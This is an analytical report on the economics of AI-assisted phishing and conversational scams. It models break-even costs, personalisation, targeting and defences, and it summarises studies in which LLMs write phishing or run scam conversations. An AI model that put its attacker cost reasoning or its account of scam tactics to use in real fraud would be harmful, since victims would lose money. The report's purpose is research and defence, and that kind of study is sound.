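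Such victims exist only if value is highly concentrated. If everyone had similar savings, nobody would be worth 100 times the average. The attacker also has to identify the valuable people before putting effort into them. Wealth and fame are concentrated and often visible. Herley estimated that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, because a few huge fortunes pull up the average. The exact figure doesn't matter as long as the share is small. A targeted attacker ignores everyone else, since contacting them would lower the average return. According to Herley, this helps explain why so many people neglect basic security and come to no harm.

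Profitable targets are hard to find even when they exist. In one of Herley's examples, only one person in 10,000 would both fall for an attack and yield enough money, but the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. To reach that rate, the attacker needs a visible sign, such as an occupation or address, that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. By comparison, mammograms give a positive result about 14.5 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it. Doctors developed that test from millions of known cases, whereas an attacker has to find victims before learning what they have in common.

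### Why many workable attacks never happen

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley asked why there is so much less harm online than seems possible. Someone who attacks a whole population has to make a profit on average, counting failed attempts. The return depends on everyone's precautions together, so a few careless people don't make an attack worthwhile. Security experts often assume instead that an attacker will find a person's weakest point, which makes sense if the attacker is determined to reach that one person.

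Their example is a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Learning the name might occasionally get an attacker into an account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An attack that works against one person can therefore lose money when tried on a large scale.

LLMs weaken this argument by making research cheaper. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, spending five minutes on each of a million people would cost about $2.9 million. Czybik and colleagues paid about three cents per person for automated research and writing, which would come to about $30,000 for a million people. The saving helps only when useful information about the target is public. Their software found no public information about almost half the staff at Braunschweig, and even a long professional profile may leave out personal details, such as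 whether someone has a dog.

Attackers' limited time also protects most people from personalised attacks. Herley pointed out that even if two million criminals were attacking two billion internet users, there would be 1,000 users for each criminal, so most people could not have a persistent attacker of their own. That protection disappears if software can do the work, including the research, for each person.

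### Attacks that are both broad and deep

Carlini and colleagues, who expect LLMs to combine personalisation with volume, use a simple formula for the value of an attack:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit

An exploit is a method of taking advantage of a weakness, usually in software. An attacker can increase its value by taking more from each victim, reaching more victims or reducing the upfront cost, which for phishing would be the cost of setting up the campaign.

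The formula explains why attacks on large numbers of people have mostly been generic. Setting up an attack is expensive, so the attacker needs many victims to recover the cost and can't afford human work on each one. Ransomware, for example, locks people's files and demands payment from every victim, because almost everyone wants their files back. Some victims might pay more to keep a particular message private, but somebody would have to read all their messages to find it.

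Carlini and colleagues tested whether an LLM could do that reading. They used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and slightly less than 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. An LLM found more than 600, with over 95% accuracy. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest LLMs cost about $60 to $100. They calculated that the LLM was worth the extra money if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that sorting out the false alarms cost nothing.

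Some of the attacks the researchers tested were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected falling prices to change that. GPT-4o mini was already more accurate on this kind of task than the original GPT-4 and cost a hundredth as much.

An LLM can also move spear phishing from Herley's second group towards the first, the scalable attacks. Heiding and colleagues estimated that their automated system took 260 hours to build, at a cost of $16,120, and five cents per email to run. On those figures, and with no human work on individual emails, 10,000 emails cost $16,620 and 20,000 cost $17,120, only 3% more. The attack remains scalable until the attacker has sent a few hundred thousand emails. After that, the five cents per email make up most of the total cost, and doubling the number of targets comes closer to doubling the cost.

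### When the list of targets is fixed

An attacker who wants to get into one company can't add more employees to the list. The only choice is what to send to each person. Personalisation pays if the extra clicks are worth more than the extra cost:

(personalised click rate − generic click rate) × value of a click > extra cost per email

The value of a click is the average profit per click, including the many clicks that earn nothing. Dividing the extra cost of personalising each message by the increase in click rate gives the break-even value of a click. Personalisation pays when a click is worth more than that.

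The next table applies this rule to people with public information at Braunschweig, where the generic emails had a click rate of 5.9%. The break-even values and ranges are new calculations based on Czybik and colleagues' counts and costs. The cost of writing by hand is seven minutes at $34.55 an hour.

| Personalisation | Extra cost per email | Gain in click rate | Break-even value of a click | 95% range |
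|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| By an LLM | $0.03 | 4.5 points | $0.66 | $0.44–1.30 |
| By hand | $4.03 | 18.4 points | $22 | $15–41 |

The expert's emails raised the click rate four times as much as the LLM's did, but they cost about 134 times as much. For an attacker who already has an LLM, writing by hand adds 13.9 percentage points to the click rate for an extra $4.00 per email, so it pays only if a click is worth more than about $29.

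Nobody has good data on what a click is worth. Heiding and colleagues use an industry estimate of $136 per successful attack. They found no credible conversion rates for phishing, so they borrow three from legitimate marketing: 0.6% for real estate, 7.9% for food and drink, and a median of 2.35% across industries. A click would then be worth $0.82 at the lowest rate, $3.20 at the median and $10.74 at the highest. LLM personalisation would pay at all three values, though only narrowly at the lowest, while personalisation by hand would not pay even at the highest.

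That result depends on wages. Heiding and colleagues put the average wage worldwide at $2.25 an hour, at which seven minutes of work costs 26 cents. The break-even value for hand-written emails then falls to $1.43 against generic emails and $1.68 against the LLM's. If a low-paid worker could match the expert's click rate, writing by hand would still pay at the median value of $3.20. But the writer at Braunschweig was a senior phishing researcher, and people with that skill may be able to earn much more than $2.25 an hour.

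Hand-written emails also pay when a single victim can lose a lot. The FBI puts the average loss per complaint of business email compromise at $123,000. An attacker who could keep that much from each payment would gain from writing by hand instead of using an LLM, even if only one in 4,300 of the extra clicks led to a payment. Herley's condition that only a few targets are valuable enough to justify human effort still holds here.

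Automation makes it less important to identify those targets in advance. With a payoff of $136, an email that costs $4.04 to write and send has to succeed about once in 34 attempts to break even, while one that costs four cents has to succeed only once in 3,400. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target, as in Herley's example, an attacker sending the $4.04 email needs a sign that is about 300 times as common among profitable targets as among other people. For the four-cent email, the sign has to be only three times as common, so a rough guess based on someone's job might be enough.

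The rule assumes that both kinds of email have the same conversion rate. If personalisation halved that rate, it would lose money no matter how much each victim was worth.

### When the budget is fixed

Someone trying to steal from consumers anywhere in the world has far more possible targets. If the attacker has a fixed amount to spend and cannot run out of people, money spent on personalising one email is money that could have paid for emails to others. The attacker should then choose the method with more clicks per dollar. Personalisation wins only if:

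personalised click rate ÷ generic click rate > personalised cost ÷ generic cost

These costs include sending as well as writing. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending an email costs one cent. If writing a generic email costs almost nothing per recipient, it costs about one cent in total, while a personalised one costs four cents with the Braunschweig system. Personalisation multiplied clicks by 1.8 but would multiply the cost by four, so generic emails would get more clicks for the same money.

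The two rules can lead to opposite choices for the same emails. With $100 and unlimited targets, an attacker could send 10,000 generic emails and get about 585 clicks, or send 2,500 personalised emails and get about 260. If the list contains only 2,500 people, generic emails to all of them would cost $25 and get about 146 clicks. Spending the other $75 on personalisation would add about 113 clicks at 66 cents each, which would be profitable if a click is worth $3.20.

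The cost of sending therefore matters as much as the cost of writing. If sending an email cost one cent, personalisation would yield more clicks per dollar only if it cost less than about 0.8 cents. Hired spam cost just under $80 per million emails in 2008, so adding three cents of personalisation would have multiplied the cost of each email by about 375, more than any plausible rise in the click rate could offset. If sending an email cost more than about four cents, LLM personalisation would yield more clicks per dollar even with unlimited targets. Measures that make sending more expensive could therefore reduce the number of messages while encouraging attackers to personalise the rest.

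Few attackers fit either case exactly. An attacker whose emails make money can spend the profits on more emails and may eventually run out of suitable targets. The budget is then no longer the limit, so the first rule applies.

### Does AI make phishing 50 times as profitable?

Heiding and colleagues reported that AI could increase the profitability of phishing by up to 50 times. Their model calculates an attacker's profit from each email as follows:

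profit = (payoff × click rate × conversion) − (hourly wage × time spent) − other costs

The calculation counts a wage for the attacker's time as a cost, because the attacker could have spent that time in an ordinary job. A profit above zero therefore means that phishing pays better than that job. The click rates come from the paper's own experiment with 101 people. Each control email is assumed to take 15 minutes of work, each expert email 30 minutes and each fully automated one a minute. Other costs are one cent for an email written by a person and five cents for one written by AI.

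At US wages and median conversion, an attacker makes $65.70 an hour more using AI than in an ordinary job, but $33.10 less sending the control email and $31.10 less sending the experts' email. At the worldwide average wage, the attacker makes $98.00 an hour using AI and $1.20 sending the experts' email, but loses 80 cents an hour sending the control email.

The 50-fold figure appears to come from hourly profits in Heiding and colleagues' 2024 paper, which used a Russian wage of $5.47. With high conversion, the AI made $338.60 an hour and the experts made $6.10, a ratio of about 56. In the 2026 version, which uses a lower wage, the same comparison gives a ratio of 36, and median conversion gives about 80. The ratio varies so much because the experts' profit is close to zero. At US wages, the experts lose money, so the ratio is not meaningful.

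The 50-fold figure mostly reflects how many emails the AI sends, rather than how much it takes from each person. In the comparison behind the ratio of 56, the AI makes $5.64 per email, less than twice the experts' $3.05, but it sends 60 emails an hour and they send two.

### What happens when one template serves everyone

The assumed working times are hard to defend for the control and expert emails, since everyone in each group received the same email. Counting 15 minutes for every copy treats bulk phishing as if the attacker wrote the message again for each recipient.

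The next table shows what happens if an attacker spends that time once and sends the result to 100,000 people. It uses US wages and median conversion, and counts no human time for the AI emails because the system can write and send them by itself. The figures are new calculations that keep Heiding and colleagues' other assumptions.

| Email | Human time | Cost per email | Revenue per recipient | Revenue per dollar spent |
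|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adapted spam | 15 minutes per email | $8.65 | $0.37 | $0.04 |
| Adapted spam | 15 minutes in total | $0.0101 | $0.37 | $36 |
| Experts' group email | 30 minutes per email | $17.29 | $1.73 | $0.10 |
| Experts' group email | 30 minutes in total | $0.0102 | $1.73 | $170 |
| Personalised by AI | None | $0.05 | $1.72 | $34 |

If the generic spam uses one template for everyone, it earns about the same per dollar spent as the AI's personalised emails. The AI's large advantage over spam came from the assumption about working time. The personalised emails still earn 4.7 times as much per recipient, so an attacker with a limited list would choose personalisation, which is consistent with the first rule.

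The near tie is a rough estimate because only three of the 26 people in the control group clicked. Given the uncertainty in that click rate alone, the spam could earn from about $13 to $92 per dollar spent. The calculation also leaves out the $16,120 cost of building the AI system. Including it would reduce the AI's revenue to about $8 per dollar spent for a campaign of 100,000 emails, although the cost would matter less if the attacker reused the system.

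Personalisation made less difference to click rates at Braunschweig, so the case for generic emails is stronger there. With those click rates, the same payoff and conversion rate, and a sending cost of one cent per email, generic emails would earn about $19 per dollar spent and LLM-personalised ones about $8.

The experts' group email does best, with the same revenue per recipient as the AI at about a fifth of the cost. It wouldn't suit 100,000 varied people as well as it suited a few students and researchers, but at US wages it would match the AI's revenue per dollar if it suited a group of about 430 people. At the worldwide average wage, the group would need only about 28. An LLM could also write the group emails, and if they worked as well as the experts' did, even smaller groups would be worthwhile.

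None of the revenue figures is a realistic forecast. In the model, the adapted spam earns 37 cents per recipient, or about $370,000 per million emails, while Storm's pharmacy campaign took in $7.86 per million. Storm was selling pills instead of stealing money, and most of its emails never reached an inbox, but those differences may not explain an almost 50,000-fold gap. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argued that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack everyone continuously and use up every profitable opportunity. By the same reasoning, if it were easy to earn $36 for every dollar spent on an email, attackers would send more until the returns fell.

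### Work after the click, filters and competition

Both break-even rules and the profit model assume that a click turns into money without further work. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this work and that their profit estimates are therefore probably too high. At US wages, five and a half minutes of work per click would cost the full $3.20 that a click is worth at median conversion. At the worldwide average wage, it would take about 85 minutes.

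Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. To steal from bank accounts, thieves therefore need money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that banks can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to fail, so the supply of mules limits the number of thefts. An attacker who already has more passwords than the mules can handle gains nothing from a higher click rate. Personalisation might still help by getting passwords to richer accounts, but neither the click rates nor the model measures that.

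The calculations also assume that defenders treat both kinds of email alike. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of Herley's article, points out that attacks on millions of people are hard to miss and lead to stronger defences. Suppose filters let through 10% of the generic emails and 50% of the personalised ones, as in the invented campaigns near the start. The revenue per dollar in the model would fall from $36 to under $4 for generic spam, and from $34 to $17 for the AI's emails. Personalisation would then be more profitable even with unlimited targets. Scam filters blocked none of the AI's emails in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment sent only about 50. A campaign of 100,000 would give filters many more chances to find a pattern.

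Defenders can use LLMs too. Heiding and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 emails with one of three commercial models cost between $3.36 and $8.94 in 2025. That is less than a cent per email, but the defender has to check legitimate emails as well. If 1% of emails are phishing, roughly the share they cite, the defender spends between 34 and 89 cents for each phishing email checked, compared with the five cents the attacker spent on it.

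Attackers also compete with each other for the same victims, which lowers the return for each of them, as Herley notes in a summary of one of his talks. If phishing with AI really paid $98 an hour where ordinary work paid $2.25, many more people would take it up. They would email the same people and try to empty the same accounts, and their targets would become more suspicious. Each attacker might end up making little more than an ordinary wage, even while the public's total losses rose.

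## Scams that begin in bulk and continue as conversation

Some of the costliest scams don't ask for money in the first message. In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays a small sum to receive something more valuable, which never arrives. In a romance scam, the fraudster poses as a friend or partner. In an investment scam, the victim puts money into something worthless or invented. These scams often start with a cheap message to many people and continue as long individual conversations with the few who reply. Until recently, only people could hold those conversations, so most of a scammer's costs came from answering replies.

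### The two stages

Job scams show the first stage clearly. For *Anansi*, Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) collected fake job offers from 7,028 phone numbers between April 2025 and January 2026. Scammers reused the same templates, changing little except the names of the recruiter and the company, and one template appeared 600 times. The researchers replied from numbers that the scammers had mostly never contacted, but 1,901 scammers answered. The scammers were evidently not keeping track of whom they had written to, and treated anyone who replied as a possible victim.

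A "trainer" then teaches the victim to do simple online tasks, such as rating products, and a website displays their growing earnings. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers ask for a deposit first. They often return the early deposits with a profit, then ask for larger ones over weeks or months.

In romance-baiting scams, the fraudster builds a relationship and then steers the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, including 115 low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. They divide the scam into three stages: the hook (first contact), the line (building trust) and the sinker (taking the money). In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on the first two stages. Senior staff took over once a victim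 trusted the scammer.

These conversations take a lot of work. For *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) set up fake social media profiles and used an LLM to answer the scammers who approached them. The LLM exchanged messages with 568 scammer accounts in seven weeks. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days. Payment details typically came up only after 70 messages or more.

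### Why a less convincing message can earn more

Scammers kept sending emails offering a share of a Nigerian fortune long after the emails had become a joke. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Herley argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) that the story helps scammers because most people don't believe it.

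Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a conversation that takes the scammer's time. Herley calls a person the scammer pursues successfully a true positive, and a person the scammer pursues for nothing a false positive. People who reply but later realise it is a scam are false positives, and they can waste hours of the scammer's time.

Suppose that a share d of the population would pay if pursued. Herley calls d the density of viable victims. Each of them brings in a net gain G, and pursuing anyone else costs C. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if the gains exceed the losses:

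d × G > (1 − d) × C, or equivalently d > C ÷ (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer who talks to everyone profits only if the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation. Otherwise, the scammer has to be selective. Scammers can't see who is gullible, but they can write an email that only gullible people will answer. Anyone who has heard of the scam, looks it up or asks a friend will probably ignore it.

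The next table gives an example with invented numbers. A scammer sends one of two openings to a million people, 100 of whom would pay $2,000 if they got into a conversation. The plausible opening attracts twice as many of these people as the other, but also 20 times as many who will never pay.

| | Implausible opening | Plausible opening |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replies from people who will pay | 40 | 80 |
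| Replies from people who will never pay | 500 | 10,000 |
| Money taken from victims | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $20 | $69,200 | −$41,600 |
| Profit if each conversation costs 10 cents | $79,946 | $158,992 |

At $20 per conversation, the implausible message makes a profit and the plausible one makes a loss. This agrees with Herley's rule, under which more than 1% of the people who reply must pay, because each payer brings a net gain of $1,980 and each wasted conversation costs $20. Among people who reply, 7.4% pay after the implausible opening and only 0.8% after the plausible one. An experiment that measured only the response rate would favour the plausible message by a factor of about 19.

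Scammers also miss many possible victims because they can't pick them out. In another of Herley's examples, a payer brings in nine times the cost of a wasted conversation. Given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, the scammer can tell which is which 90% of the time. If 10% of the population would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of those people. If only 1% would pay, the figure is 34%. A tenfold fall in the share of people who would pay therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

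Herley based this explanation on a model and the wording of the emails, with no data on how many people replied or paid. Scammers may have kept the Nigerian story simply because they copied each other's templates. But the general point holds whenever handling replies takes a lot of work and few of the people who reply will pay.

### What cheap replies should change

If a conversation costs almost nothing, scammers have little reason to discourage people who won't pay from replying. In the invented example, the plausible opening is more profitable than the implausible one when a conversation costs less than about $8.40. At 10 cents a conversation, it earns twice as much, and victims lose twice as much.

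Soon after chatbots became widely available, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that the work of persuading people limited scams more than the number of replies did. They predicted that an LLM could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, and that many more people would fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than for an email from someone claiming to be a king's son.

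Scammers could always have made their first message more plausible without an LLM, simply by not claiming to be from Nigeria, but they couldn't have answered everyone who would then have replied.

In Herley's model, cheaper conversations would also lead the scammer to pursue many more people who would never pay. If 1% of people would pay and a wasted conversation cost a hundredth as much as before, the scammer's best strategy would be to pursue 98% of the people who would pay, up from 34%, and 62% of everyone else, up from 1.3%. The number of victims would almost triple, but the number of wasted conversations would rise nearly 50-fold. These are new calculations that keep the other numbers from Herley's example.

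The prediction depends on whether LLMs can hold these conversations well and cheaply enough, and on whether scammers change their methods as a result.

### A week of conversation with an LLM

Gressel and colleagues tested the trust-building stage on volunteers, mostly from a university community. They told the volunteers that the study was about online relationships and that they would get to know two people over WhatsApp. One of the two was actually an LLM agent. Participants agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. Both partners tried to build trust using methods from real scams, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

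Participants trusted the LLM more on a combined score from three questionnaires, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The gap was clearest for emotional trust, while the difference in how reliable the partner seemed was small enough to be due to chance. Participants also sent most of their messages to the LLM, and several described it as a good listener.

When asked to install an app, about ten of the 22 participants (46%) did so for the LLM and about four (18%) for the human. Each participant dealt with both partners. By this report's calculation, chance would produce a gap this large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps. The LLM recommended a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game, so some people may have preferred the productivity tool.

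The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. Professional scammers have months of practice, so they might have done better. Participants had also agreed to keep talking, whereas in a real scam many people stop replying early. And installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing savings. The experiment shows that an LLM can keep up a friendly relationship for a week and gain at least as much trust as a briefly trained person, but not how many people would lose money.

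### Shorter scams by text and phone

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested a much quicker scam, in which a seller offers free furniture online, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten LLMs each played the seller in 120 conversations. The same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities.

The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Some models refused to play the seller or warned the buyer. When the model did act as the seller, three of the four kinds of buyer paid 87% to 92% of the time. The fourth kind, who wanted to know who the seller was, paid only 21% of the time.

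Squire warns against treating these as success rates with people. The buyers were LLMs prompted to want the furniture and told what would persuade them to pay. The test is more useful for measuring which models will run a scam and how much it costs. The conversations cost about $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each, counting both sides. If a victim pays $35, the scammer needs one payment in about 2,300 conversations to cover that cost. A person who spent ten minutes on each conversation would need one in about 93 at $2.25 an hour, the worldwide average wage used by Heiding and colleagues, or one in six at the average US wage.

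Cheap automated conversation could change this kind of scam the most, because taking $35 from each victim doesn't pay for much human work. But this calculation leaves out the cost of creating accounts that the marketplace won't delete and of moving the money afterwards.

Phone calls can be automated too. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), 240 participants played a company secretary and took a call from an AI system that tried to get confidential information, and 124 of them (52%) gave it away. The share fell from 46 of 60 in the first wave, where participants had only been told to act professionally, to 20 of 60 in the fourth. The researchers concluded that awareness training can help but isn't enough. The information was invented, so participants had nothing of their own to lose and may have been less careful than a real secretary.

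Experiments with real money but no fraud suggest that conversation does not always change what people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than skilled people in live conversations, and one of its four studies involved real charity donations. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment with 572 people, neither ChatGPT's advice nor another person's changed how participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. An adviser has less reason than a fraudster to push for a particular decision, so this result may be weak evidence about scams.

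### Do scammers still have to save their effort?

Evidence from real operations, most of it from 2025 or earlier, suggests that scammers still screened people and gave up on some of them. They would have had little reason to do either if replying had already required almost no money or effort.

Gressel and colleagues' interviewees said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than LLMs. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT at work, but none described a system that handled the whole trust-building stage by itself. Workers had to find out a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and their team then dropped targets who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts.

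The scammers who contacted Spokoyny and colleagues' fake profiles also tried to avoid wasting time. Most conversations included questions that tested whether the target was real, and scammers asked for a selfie in 20% of them. Some used a codeword that Nigerian scammers use to recognise each other, so that they don't try to cheat a fellow fraudster. In Pitumpe and Rahmati's study, 89% of scammers stopped writing within a day of the researchers' last reply. An automated system could keep sending reminders for weeks at almost no cost.

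Some first messages are still unconvincing. Many of the job offers in Pitumpe and Rahmati's collection had poor grammar, and some promised $250 to $500 a day for about an hour's work. However, most of their sample came from websites where people report scams. Messages that nobody recognised as scams would not appear there, so crude openings are probably overrepresented in the collection.

Romance-baiting scams fit Herley's theory in a different way. They often begin with a text that seems meant for someone else or a friendly comment on social media, and replying to either is reasonable. The scammers can tolerate many false positives because a single victim may lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars and the operation pays its coerced workers very little. They therefore screen people during the conversation instead of through the first message. These scams had plausible openings and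 a large pool of possible victims before anyone automated the conversation, so cheap LLMs may change them less than they change scams that take small amounts.

The cost of LLMs has also fallen since many of the interviews. At peak use, the LLM in Spokoyny and colleagues' system cost only about $2 a day, although people still had to check the conversations regularly. The interviewees' claim that forced labour is cheaper may already be out of date for some scams.

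### Fake victims as a defence

Herley suggested that defenders could make scams less profitable by adding false positives, such as fake victims who waste scammers' time. LLMs make fake victims easy to create, but if an LLM also writes the scammer's replies, an extra hour of conversation wastes little of the scammer's time.

Fake victims can harm scammers by getting them to reveal the bank accounts they use to receive money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which 30% of a scammer's targets are fake. In the model, cutting the cost of each message to an eighth stopped scammers from giving up on conversations early. The average conversation lengthened from 9.9 turns to 13.4, and average profit per conversation rose by 37%.

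But longer conversations also gave the fake victims more chances to learn account details. The scammers ran out of accounts after 543 conversations instead of 758, so their total profit hardly changed. The model assumes the scammers can't replace the accounts, and many of its numbers are also assumptions. At the original cost per message, scamming became unprofitable only when more than half of all targets were fake, which would be very hard to achieve.

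### Tailoring after the first reply

Scammers personalise these scams mainly during the conversation. One scammer asked a fake profile called Jason about his age, work and sleep schedule. When Jason said he tried to be in bed by 23:00, the scammer claimed to go to bed at around 23:30. Another sent news of the Baltimore Ravens to a profile from Baltimore that liked baseball, although the Ravens play American football.

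The scammer doesn't need to research targets before contacting them, because they provide the information themselves. Once a conversation starts, the scammer can tailor it even to people about whom no information is public, such as almost half the staff at Braunschweig.

In a conversation, a scammer can also wait to hear a person's objections and adapt to them, whereas the sender of a single email has to anticipate them. Squire's cautious buyers disliked paying in advance, but almost all who paid did so after the seller offered to take half the money on delivery.

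It is still unknown how much this tailoring adds. The experiment by Gressel and colleagues did not compare a tailored conversation with a scripted one, because both partners could adapt to the participant. Job scammers seem to manage with a lot of repetition. Pitumpe and Rahmati found the same message about a training code in 113 conversations, and the same description of a 60-minute training session in 93.

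In the formula for expected loss, reach determines how many messages the scammer sends, while tailoring the conversation affects conversion and the loss per victim. The two act at different stages, so the scammer doesn't have to choose between them as a phisher with a fixed budget does. But when human workers handle the conversations, their time limits how far reach can grow. If they are already handling as many as they can, doubling the number of first messages only produces replies that nobody has time to answer.

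Automating the conversation would remove that limit and make each extra first message more valuable. Romance-baiting operations would then depend more on the senior staff who take the money. Gressel and colleagues' interviewees considered taking the money too important to leave to software.

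## What criminals do with language models and where the money is lost

By April 2025, spammers were using LLMs to write at least half of the spam in one large collection of real emails, mostly to improve the wording and produce variants. But phishing accounts for only about 1% of the financial losses that people report to the FBI. The largest losses come from investment fraud and business email compromise, and few victims of either mention AI.

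### What LLMs write for spammers

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. The emails weren't labelled as human-written or AI-written, so the researchers used their dates to measure how often three detectors raised false alarms. People almost certainly wrote all the emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so any of those that a detector flagged as AI-written counted as a false alarm. The researchers also tested the detectors on emails that they had generated with LLMs.

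All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. The most precise one flagged 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise as AI-written in April 2025. The researchers treat both figures as minimums, because a detector that rarely raises false alarms tends to miss some AI-written emails. For example, if a detector raised no false alarms but caught only 80% of AI-written emails, and it flagged 51% of spam, the true share would be 51% ÷ 0.8, or about 64%.

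The LLM-written emails were more formal than the others and had fewer grammatical errors, but they were no more urgent. Hao concludes that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies (quoted in Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

Attackers also use LLMs to produce several versions of the same email. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) suggests that they are testing which wording gets past defences and draws the most clicks, as advertisers do. They may instead just want the emails to differ enough that they don't look like copies. Testing would require recording how each version performed, and the emails can't show whether anyone did that. LLMs improve on an old technique, since the Storm botnet was already using templates to vary its spam in 2008.

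Rewording bulk email could make it more profitable without any personalisation or research on the recipients. In the formula for expected loss, better grammar could raise the response rate, and varied wording could raise the share of emails delivered.

Barracuda links the lower share in business email compromise to the precision of these attacks, which typically target a senior person who can approve a payment. A fraudster who writes to one finance director saves little time by automating the email. Detection may also be harder if these emails are shorter than spam, because a detector has less text to analyse.

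### What the detectors miss

The collection contains only emails that Barracuda caught. If LLMs help emails get past filters, the most successful ones are missing and the true share is higher. The false-alarm rates were measured on emails written in 2022. If people's writing has since become more like an LLM's, for instance through better grammar tools, the detectors may now raise more false alarms.

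A share also doesn't show whether the total has grown. If people kept writing as much spam as before and LLMs added the rest, a 51% share would mean the amount of spam had roughly doubled, but if spammers only replaced their old text with LLM output, the amount would be unchanged. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* describes AI as mainly a way to produce large volumes of cleaner text, but the percentages support only the claim that the text is cleaner. They also don't show how many spammers use LLMs, because one group that sends a lot of email could account for much of the total.

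The detectors analyse only the text of the email. An attacker might use an LLM to research a target, answer replies or search a stolen mailbox, and still write the email by hand. In a scam that continues as a conversation, the attacker would use the LLM mostly after the first message.

Nor does the study measure clicks or losses, so it can't show whether the new emails did any more harm than the old ones.

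### A sudden jump in December 2025

A newer count puts AI's share far lower for most of 2025. It comes from Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing and collects the suspicious emails they report. According to its *Phishing Trends Report*, AI-generated emails made up 1% to 4% of reported threats until December 2025, when the share jumped to 56%. It fell to 40% in January 2026. Hoxhunt calls the December jump a 14-fold increase, measured from 4%, the top of the earlier range.

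Hoxhunt's figure for early 2025 does not necessarily contradict the 51%. Hao and colleagues studied emails that a filter had caught, while Hoxhunt counts phishing emails that got past filters and that someone then noticed. Phishing may also use less AI than ordinary spam, as business email compromise does.

SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026) reports that the signs of AI in phishing emails included descriptive comments in the HTML, the code that controls how an email looks. Recipients don't normally see these comments. The comments don't reliably show whether an LLM wrote the text, because an attacker could use one only for the layout, or use one for the text and leave no comments.

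A jump that large in one month is more likely to have come from a few large campaigns, or from one popular tool that leaves comments in its code, than from thousands of attackers taking up AI at the same time. Hoxhunt is the only source for the figures, and it sells training against the threat they describe.

### A phishing service with AI built in

Better evidence that criminals use AI for personalisation comes from reports on EvilTokens, a service they use to break into Microsoft 365 accounts. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, explains that the victim logs in on Microsoft's own website, which gives the attacker access. The attacker doesn't need a fake login page or the victim's password.

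Microsoft reported in early 2026 that attackers had automated such a campaign from start to finish and used generative AI to write emails matched to the victim, which Microsoft calls "hyper-personalized". An email matched only to the victim's type of job, though, would be group tailoring. Microsoft runs the accounts under attack, so it can see logins that an outside security company can't.

The service also helps criminals run attacks in large numbers. mnemonic's *EvilTokens* describes a marketplace on the messaging app Telegram that offers customer support, referral rewards and tools for sending email. Someone with little technical skill can therefore run a campaign without building anything. Paubox, an email security company, cites a Microsoft executive who told The Register that 10 to 15 separate campaigns of this type had started every day since mid-March 2026, with hundreds of compromises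 a day. That averages tens of compromises per campaign.

*Organised crime operating like a tech startup* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the group increased its AI-enabled attacks by 1,380% in 2026, to almost 15 times the earlier level, and that AI enabled personalisation as well as scale. A large percentage rise is easy to reach from a low starting point. It also doesn't show whether the genuine login page, the ready-made tools or the AI-written emails attracted criminals to the service.

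Attackers also use AI after breaking into an account. mnemonic describes an "AI Analysis" feature that helps users of the service decide what to do with a compromised account. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found a related control panel with functions for reading email and carrying out business email compromise. An attacker can therefore send phishing emails widely, see which accounts they get into, and save the detailed work for the most valuable ones. A stolen mailbox shows who pays whom and which invoices are due, which is more useful for fraud than anything in a public profile. Carlini and colleagues tested a similar idea by using an LLM to search the Enron emails.

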